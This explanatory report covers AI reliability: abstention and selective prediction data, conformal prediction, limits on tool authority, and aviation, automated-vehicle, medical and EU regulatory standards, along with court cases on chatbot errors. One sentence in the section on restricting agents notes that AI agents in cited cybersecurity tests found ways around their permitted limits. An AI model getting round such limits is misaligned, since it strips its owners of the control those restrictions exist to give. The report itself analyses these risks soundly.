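| Check only the risky tenth | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.95 |
| Check a tenth, half of them risky | $0.50 | $1.45 | $1.95 |
| Check a random tenth | $0.50 | $2.25 | $2.75 |

The saving depends entirely on telling risky queries from safe ones. Checking a random tenth of queries costs more than never checking. If the tool flags a tenth of all queries, checking those costs less than never checking only when more than 22.5% of them are risky. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that calibration doesn't guarantee this ability to discriminate. Many current agents' confidence ratings discriminate poorly.

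Even the best policy in the table lets 900 errors through in a million queries, compared with 5,000 without checks. It minimises average cost but doesn't guarantee that any one answer is correct. The limit also depends on how much an error could cost. If that were $50,000, the limit would fall to 0.01%, and even the safer queries would need a check. If the check caught only 80% of errors, the limit would be C ÷ (0.8 × L), or 1.25% in the original example, because a weaker check is worth paying for less often.

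### The price of abstaining

Selective prediction means that a tool answers only if it is confident enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with describing the trade-off between errors and refusals. Coverage is the share of queries that the tool answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy and the share of questions it answers need to be judged together. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

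Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the effect of abstaining on 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told that only right answers would earn credit, it answered almost everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining therefore lost about six right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. Guessing would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a right answer were almost ten times the harm of a wrong one.

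The trade-off was less favourable in an experiment with four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | about 2 |
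| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | about 4 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | about 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | about 3 |

Giving up one right answer to avoid two wrong ones makes sense for someone asking about a drug dose, but it might not for someone preparing for a pub quiz. The method also can't catch a mistake that a model makes both times, so about 13% to 37% of the answers the models still gave were wrong.

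Telling the models that there was a penalty of three or nine points for each error was not enough. Without the second answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Newer models may abstain more sensibly, but *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at handling questions that have no answer.

Zhang and colleagues examined the withheld answers of three small open models. When the researchers estimated confidence by sampling several answers and comparing their meanings, about 15% of the withheld answers were right. When they used a cruder estimate, based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, about 41% were right.

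These models made many errors, so most of the answers they withheld were likely to be wrong. With a more accurate tool, a larger share of the withheld answers would be correct. When errors are expensive enough, most abstentions will look unnecessary afterwards. In the $500 example, checking the queries that the tool passed on would still have been the cheapest policy, even though the tool would have been right on 95.9% of them.

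The harm from an abstention also depends on what happens next. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Dutch researchers tested a rule on past breast scans. The AI decided alone in the 38% of cases where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest as usual. The rule found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything. Women lost nothing when the AI abstained, because they still got the standard service, but a chatbot user who gets "I don't know" may have no other source of help.

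The AI in the Dutch study missed one cancer while it was certain. The first of the two radiologists also missed it, but the second caught it. Under the new rule, nobody would have looked at that scan.

A tool also needs to abstain less often to reduce its errors when it can look things up. *MuninAI* (2026) describes research software that searches a collection of documents before it answers. On questions whose source was in the collection, the error rate among the software's answers fell by a factor of eight to eleven, while the share of questions it answered fell by at most four percentage points. In another comparison, the error rate fell from 52% to 10%, but the share of questions answered fell from 84% to 63%.

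### Thresholds that fail some users

A single confidence threshold can lead to very different service for speakers of different languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to three AI services that sort requests into fixed categories. A service handled a request automatically if its confidence was at least 90%, and otherwise passed it to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified a question about the time in three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer.

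Overall, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests and 36% of Swahili ones. It deferred 22% of English requests and 32% of Swahili ones despite having the right answer. The services rarely made errors on the requests they handled in any language, so an audit of errors alone would miss this gap. With a separate threshold for each language, set to target 5% errors, gpt-6-luna still handled 58% of English requests and an average of about 41% in the other languages. Translating requests into English first nearly closed the gap at the 90% threshold.

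A threshold can also fail when the questions change. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a trivia question was right. The system released an answer only if this estimate exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 85%, it released answers to 21% of new trivia questions, and 11% of those answers were wrong, within the 15% that the threshold allows. On a different set of factual questions, it released answers to only 4%, and 34% of those were wrong.

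That 34% comes from only about 65 answers, and the automatic grading rejected some correct answers. Even after Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the grades, they could not show that answering was better than declining every question in the second set. An office that sets a threshold using last year's queries has the same problem if its customers start asking about something new.

In rare cases, a model is less accurate when it reports more confidence. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the 10% it was most confident about. Such a complete reversal may mean that the model misread the question about its confidence,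 but a company that relied on those ratings would still have acted on the least accurate answers.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Instead of declining, a tool can return several answers. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing how many, so that the set contains the right answer at a rate the user fixes in advance. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version for numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower someone's blood pressure. A version for diagnoses works in much the same way:

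1. Choose a hit rate, for example 90%.
2. Set aside some cases with known answers that the tool has not trained on, for example 999.
3. Give each case an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the right disease.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cutoff. With n cases, the position is the hit rate × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new patient, return every disease whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

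If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every disease with a probability of at least 15%. If the tool gives influenza a probability of 92%, the patient's set contains only influenza. If the tool gives four possible diseases probabilities of 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%, the set contains the first three, so the doctor can see that the tool's prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the tool is, although a bad tool will return long lists. It may not hold if the hospital starts seeing a different kind of patient.

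The 90% is an average over all patients. If the hit rate is 95% for the common nine-tenths of cases and 45% for a rare tenth, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the method meets its 90% guarantee. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's predictions could meet a 95% average and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

A per-query guarantee would require a hit rate of at least 1 − α for almost every input x, whatever the distribution of the data:

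P(the set contains the right answer | the input is x) ≥ 1 − α

Barber and colleagues restate a proof, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully guarantee reliability on each query. For numerical predictions, such a guarantee would require ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats the result as a fundamental limit.

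A patient's exact combination of age, history and test results has probably never occurred before. Using other patients' outcomes to predict this patient's requires assuming that similar patients respond similarly. Without that assumption, this patient could be an exception, and only a range that includes every possible outcome is certain to contain theirs.

The proof rules out a guarantee that needs no assumptions, but a tool may still be reliable on a particular query. If doctors assume that outcomes change smoothly with age, for example, a method can approach the desired hit rate for each patient as the data grow. The proof also doesn't cover queries that recur exactly. If thousands of people type the same question, a company can test the answer.

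A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A tool can achieve a 95% hit rate in all such groups by aiming for 99.5% overall. It would then miss 0.5% of all cases, and even if every miss fell in one group of that size, they would make up only 5% of the group. This requires much longer lists or wider ranges, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

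The task is easier if the hospital names the groups in advance and calculates a cutoff for each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops this idea. But each group then needs its own cases with known answers. A 99% hit rate requires at least 99 cases per group, and 99.999% requires at least 99,999, because with fewer the position in step 4 lies beyond the end of the list. The rare groups that most need protection are the hardest to collect data for. Equal hit rates also don't make a tool equally useful to everyone. gpt-6-luna gave a single answer to a larger share of requests in English than in other languages, and the gap grew when Yao and colleagues calculated a cutoff for each language.

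Buyers should also check which rate a guarantee covers. Terven and colleagues distinguish the chance that a query gets a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers a tool gives. A tool that answers 10% of queries and gets half of those wrong gives a wrong answer to only 5% of all queries. An ordinary hit rate also counts every miss equally, so the 10% of patients whose disease is missing from the set could include the ones in most danger. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* describes related methods that control other risks that the user chooses, which could give severe misses more weight.

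### Limiting what a tool can do

A company that can't make errors less frequent may still be able to limit the loss from each one. In the $500 example, capping that loss at $50 would raise the limit C/L to 10%, and even the risky tenth would not be worth checking.

Limiting a tool to a short list of permitted outputs rules out whole kinds of error. The services that Yao and colleagues tested could choose only among 59 categories, so they could not return one outside the list. But they could still choose the wrong one, and in English they failed to choose the right one for 12% to 22% of requests. A list can also lack the right answer. A tool that can only recommend skin creams has nothing suitable for a patient with skin cancer, unless "see a doctor" is on the list. A $50 cap on each refund doesn't cap the total either, since a single fault that issued 100,000 wrong $50 refunds overnight would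 cost $5 million.

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The owner lists the tools the agent may use, the actions it must never take, and the actions that need a person's confirmation. Separate software enforces the list, so the agent can't waive it. The agent can still do harm with a permitted action. It may also find a way around the limits, as agents have done in cybersecurity tests that Pan and colleagues cite.

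Making actions reversible reduces the harm from errors that someone notices in time. If a storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a team can recover a file that an agent wrongly deleted, but only if someone notices the loss within those 30 days. Other actions can't be reversed, such as leaking a medical record or giving a patient a drug.

In a few fields, a program can check every answer, which is the closest thing to a per-query guarantee. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why this works for code and mathematical proofs. The checker runs the code or verifies the proof, and the result doesn't depend on how the AI found the answer. But running code on one input shows only that it works for that input, and a valid proof may not prove what the user meant. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions models that prove each answer to a fixed checker, but people have to design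 those checkers by hand, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one for general medical advice.

Where no such program exists, companies can ask a model to check the answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models checked their own work. On one set of questions, this raised the share a small model could answer from 1% to 46%, at a 10% error rate. On a test of truthfulness, the gains were modest or unstable, and the paper warns that self-checking can do harm if it raises confidence in wrong answers. A model from another company is not a fully independent checker either. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies.

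A human reviewer may catch mistakes that models share, but people check less carefully when errors are rare. Reviewers also need a source of information other than the tool's output. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an AI maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician could catch the mistake with the latest manual, but probably not from the assistant's summary alone.

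Review is also slow. If a service received a million queries a day and sent a tenth of them to reviewers, who spent five minutes on each, it would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. A service with fewer reviewers could have them check only actions that are both severe and irreversible, but more of the smaller errors would then get through.

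## What standards do regulators and courts apply?

When nobody can review every decision a machine makes, a regulator has to decide in advance which failures it will tolerate and how often. Aviation authorities set explicit numerical limits. Regulators of cars, medical software and general AI rely more on broad duties, and courts usually consider one failure at a time.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

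The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) groups the possible failures of an airliner's systems by their consequences and sets a limit for each group. European regulators use the same scale.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
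| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits apply separately to each way a system can fail. Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators required new aircraft to do no worse, so all their catastrophic system failures together could happen at most once in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, which limits each to once in a billion flight hours. The 100 was a round guess, so the limit is less exact than it looks.

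On this scale, a catastrophic failure has to be a million times rarer than a minor one. The rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault. By contrast, in the Princeton study of AI agents, the worst violation counted only four times as heavily as the mildest.

Test flights alone can't show that an aircraft meets the limit. The 3/n rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure, so meeting the limit would take 3 billion failure-free flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years. Engineers therefore test the components and use the results to calculate how often the whole system would fail. Suppose a control computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 300,000 hours of testing without a failure could support, and the aircraft carries two of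 them. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the rate the limit allows. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a fault in shared software, the pair fails once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate the limit allows.

For software, the FAA accepts compliance with a standard called DO-178C instead of asking for a failure rate. Under this standard, developers must meet 71 objectives if a fault could be catastrophic and 26 if it would be minor. They have to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. That would be very hard to do for a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from code written for each requirement.

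An argument from design can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system in normal flight only as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and quickly correct it. That classification allowed the system to rely on one sensor at a time. After false sensor readings, one aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

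### A safety case for automated cars

Vehicle regulators also combine testing and argument, but they don't set numbers as aviation does. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. One regulation is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle model before sale, and a companion version is for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

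The first of these, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It should therefore take effect around the end of January 2027, much later than UN News expected ("roughly one month").

The rules centre on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a maker might claim that its car is safe near roadworks and support this with narrower claims, such as that the car recognises cones in heavy rain and stops if it can't identify the open lane. The maker would then support each narrower claim with evidence from simulations,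 test tracks and public roads. Officials can audit the maker, ask for demonstrations or order more tests. They also judge whether the simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.

Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes on a website that tracks vehicle rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). This makes sense for rare failures, because a maker can explain what its car will do in a situation too unusual to appear in any reasonable number of test miles. But a maker can't address a danger it hasn't thought of, and it has a commercial reason not to look too hard. The approach therefore depends heavily on whether the officials who read the safety case have the skill and time to find what is missing.

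The regulation also requires, "as a general concept", a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but leaves makers to work out what that means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which a maker could either compare its car with a model of a reference driver or check that the car behaves as a careful driver would. The guidance would not favour either approach. Two makers could therefore meet the same standard with evidence that is not directly comparable.

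Makers must keep monitoring their cars after release and record safety data. Since severe crashes are rare, regulators are looking for earlier warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tracking this distance could show that a fleet is becoming less safe long before a fatal crash. It would probably not have revealed that Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes, where there may be no vehicle ahead.

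The same listing includes a Japanese paper on cars that use one AI model for everything from seeing the road to steering. It warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a car's decisions or find the cause of a crash. That would weaken a safety case, which depends on explaining why the car will do the right thing. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of a framework rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

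The United States helped write the rules but has moved more slowly at home. The road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance one topic at a time, including safety cases and roadworks, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A safety defect can lead to a recall regardless of the fleet's overall record, as Waymo's recalls over closed lanes and school buses show.

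### Which human driver?

Britain has had to decide more precisely which driver an automated car should match. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales considered three possible standards in their 2022 report on automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

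Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed on how much safer, and some thought all three standards too low. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settled part of the question. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

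The Department for Transport published the draft principles in *Automated vehicles* on June 17, 2026. It prefers the careful and competent driver to the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. Without drunk drivers, the human rate of serious crashes might be about 40% lower, in which case a car 20% safer than the average driver would still be more dangerous than the average sober driver.

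The principles also require makers to use the right comparison. Data on human drivers should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. No ready-made data of this kind exist. Police records show who crashed, but calculating a crash rate for careful drivers also requires an estimate of how many miles they drive.

Some of the 80 people and organisations that answered an earlier call for evidence considered even this standard too low. The Department for Transport's summary includes the argument that the standard would allow as many deaths as there are now, and a suggestion that automated vehicles should be ten times safer than people. Others feared that a higher standard would raise costs and delay vehicles that could save lives. The department sided with the second group. It found that nobody had defined a standard above "careful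 and competent", and that many of the behaviours people proposed for one were already part of the lower standard.

That is a good reason to reject a vague higher standard, but a weaker one for rejecting a specific standard such as "ten times safer". The public may also prefer a higher standard. Research by the consultancy DG Cities, which the department cites, found that a safety level above that of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. Participants in the department's six workshops moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than average.

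### One manoeuvre or a million miles

The department also chose to base the decision to let a vehicle on the road on how it behaves in particular situations, rather than on the number of crashes across a whole fleet. Officials will consider ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's design limits.

Some respondents asked for a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this mainly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. The 3/n rule supports that view. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, roughly one for every 210 million vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive about 630 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than the present average. That is more than twice the distance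 Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. The department adds that collision records are unreliable in some police areas, and that crash counts become available only after the decision they should inform.

Judging behaviour catches some failures that fleet averages miss. None of Waymo's reported entries into closed lanes ended in a collision, so they left its crash record unchanged. In Britain, such entries could breach the principle on traffic law, which covers temporary restrictions at roadworks. Failing to obey police hand signals could breach a separate principle on emergency services. An official could act on a single incident of this kind. The department expects to use the same list of behaviours to help judge an incident after release and decide on a penalty.

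Inferring safety from behaviour is harder. The department believes that if automated vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. British officials are adapting the methods of human driving examiners for this purpose, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to train as examiners. But a driving test works for people because someone who copes with an hour of ordinary traffic can usually cope with other driving situations. AI systems can fail at things people find easy, so a good test drive is weaker evidence of safety for a machine than for a person.

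The British government must also assess the fleet every year against both of the Act's aims, so fleet outcomes will count after release, in addition to behaviour. This order seems sensible because officials can check behaviour before the first passenger rides and can later learn from the fleet's crashes whether good behaviour in tests was enough.

A better average could still leave some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, ten of them cyclists, and automated vehicles would kill 50 people, 15 of them cyclists. Total deaths would halve, but the risk to cyclists would rise by 50%. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, name this transfer of risk among the reasons why "safer than a human driver" is not enough. Under the sixth British principle, makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in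 risk to any group of road users. The principle does not define "disproportionate", so the cyclists in this example would have a strong complaint, but it is uncertain whether it would succeed.

The consultation closed on September 9. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government had not published its own response by early December. Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final version would come before it for approval in 2027.

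### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctors gradually reduce their checks as more patients are treated. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

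Reviewing this few cases reveals little about rare harm. If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the true rate of harmful mistakes could still be about 3%. After 500 cases with no harmful mistakes, it could be 0.6%, or six patients in every 1,000. A tool that makes a harmful mistake once in 100 prescriptions has a 37% chance of making none in the first 100, and a tool that makes one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of making none in the first 500.

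These figures also depend on the physician noticing every mistake. A doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the 81st less carefully. And a doctor who looks only at the record won't know about a rash that develops two weeks later unless the patient reports it.

Weekly samples will find a rare fault slowly. Suppose the tool later issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them harmful, and a physician checks 50. Each week's sample has a 5% chance of including the harmful one, so finding the first would take 20 weeks on average, and by then about 20 patients would have received a harmful prescription. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner.

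The short list of permitted drugs probably protects patients more than the counting does. It excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The tool may still choose a cream that irritates someone's skin, or treat a condition that needs a doctor as if it were acne, but it can't prescribe the most dangerous option. Utah can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence here than it should for a tool that prescribes heart medicine or opioids. If the state adds drugs to the list, results from the first 500 acne patients will provide very little evidence about them.

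### What the FDA asks about errors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. It asks whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, rather than applying a single accuracy threshold to all AI devices. An error rate that is acceptable for one device may therefore be unacceptable for another.

The FDA usually looks at different kinds of error separately. In 2018 it authorised an AI system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The trial's minimums were 85% for sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity, missing about one sick patient in eight, and 90.7% specificity. A single accuracy figure could have hidden a high rate of missed disease, because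 most of the patients were healthy. But sensitivity doesn't distinguish missed mild cases from missed severe ones.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices report how uncertain their results are, whether repeated measurements agree, and how performance varies between groups of patients. It also wanted users to know a device's limitations, and encouraged makers to plan how they would monitor its performance after sale. These recommendations cover much of what an average leaves out, but rare errors will still mostly be found once a device is in use, because a trial of several hundred patients is far too small to reveal an error that affects one in 10,000.

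The maker of a medical device on sale must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The duty also covers a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A single such event must be reported, whatever the device's average accuracy. Many general chatbots fall outside these rules because their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment, even though people use them to ask about symptoms.

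### Accuracy duties for general AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whose use the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their working lives. Makers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measure they used.

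Robustness here means that a system should withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example by having a backup or switching to a safe state. If the system keeps learning after release, its maker must limit the risk that biased outputs become its training data. It must also resist attacks such as deliberately corrupted training data.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the detailed technical standards were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI safety components in products such as lifts and toys.

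The word "appropriate" is vague. A company could declare 95% accuracy for a hiring tool without showing that most of its errors affect applicants with foreign qualifications. Article 9 of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring makers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. An acceptable overall risk therefore can't make up for an unacceptable risk from one hazard. But somebody still has to judge what is "acceptable", as with the UN's "unreasonable risk".

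The US standards institute NIST has drafted voluntary advice on testing language models with benchmarks. In March 2026, Princeton University researchers proposed that the final version treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. They note that NIST already calls "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI in an earlier framework. NIST's draft describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, and the researchers want its advice on reporting results to cover the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

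The researchers also say developers should not present a single test run as proof that a model can reliably do something, and should make clear whether a tool is meant to help a person or act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help someone who checks its work but not to replace them. The researchers also want reliability thresholds to inform release decisions, as such thresholds do for aircraft.

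The proposal would give buyers much better information at modest cost, because it mostly requires running existing tests several times under varied conditions. But bad benchmarks could undermine it. The researchers found that wrong answer keys distort reliability measures even more than accuracy measures, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. NIST's advice is also voluntary, and a developer with poor reliability scores has little reason to publish them unless customers insist.

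### Is a good average a defence in court?

A court usually has to decide who should pay for one failure. In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about the airline's policy. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member rejected that and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal member saw no reason why a customer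 should have to check one part of the site against another.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody considered its average accuracy. Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless, that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable and that doing so caused a loss. Proof that 99% of the chatbot's answers were right would have been relevant only to carelessness, and even there it would have been weak evidence, because it would not show whether anyone had checked the answers about refunds.

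American judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

An office can use the same comparison to decide when to check a tool's answers. A low error rate reduces P, which can justify skipping an expensive precaution but is a weak reason to skip a cheap one. If 10,000 customers a year ask about bereavement fares and 1% get a wrong answer that costs them $650, the yearly loss is $65,000. Checking the chatbot's answers on that topic against the airline's own policy would surely cost less.

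A later case had the opposite outcome. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the story was false and never published it, and Walters could show no damage. The judge also found no evidence of negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and reasoned that holding the company liable just because its system could make mistakes would remove the need to prove fault.

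The ruling comes closest to accepting a good general record as a defence, but OpenAI benefited from evidence of care, not from an accuracy score. The facts were also unusually favourable to OpenAI because nobody believed the story about Walters. Moffatt, by contrast, lost money because he believed an airline's answer about its own fares. A person who lost a job because an employer believed a story like the one about Walters would have a much stronger case. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere.

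When a product injures someone, the average may matter even less. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her companion. The driver had dropped his phone and was pressing the accelerator. The jury held Tesla liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has long published figures showing more miles between crashes with Autopilot than for the average American car. Even if those figures are sound, the jury could not have determined from them whether a defect or a missing warning had contributed to this crash.

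A new EU directive on product liability will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

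A high failure rate can count against a maker under such rules. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that if pacemakers of one model have an abnormally high risk of failure, a court may treat every pacemaker of that model as defective, even one that has not failed. A maker with a low failure rate can still be liable, because a patient can show that their own device was faulty.

A good average reduces how often a company has to pay. In the earlier example, Tool B caused ten losses of $5,000 in a million queries. If its maker had to compensate all ten customers, the cost would be $50,000, or five cents per query, which it could add to the price or insure against. Each of the ten would still be entitled to the full $5,000, however many other customers had received correct answers.

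## Should average harm or the worst case decide?

Compensation settles who pays after a failure, but a hospital or regulator first has to decide whether to allow the tool. One standard is to choose the option with the least expected harm. Another is to cap the probability of severe outcomes, even if average harm increases. A regulator can also guarantee each person a minimum level of protection that no benefit to other people can override.

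### Choosing the lowest expected harm

The argument for this standard has three premises:

1. An injury matters equally whoever suffers it, and however many other people suffer one at the same time.
2. Every option leads to some harm, including refusing the tool.
3. Decision-makers can estimate the harms well enough to compare the options.

If all three are true, choosing anything else means accepting extra injuries for no good reason. Linnerooth-Bayer quotes Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought officials have a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible".

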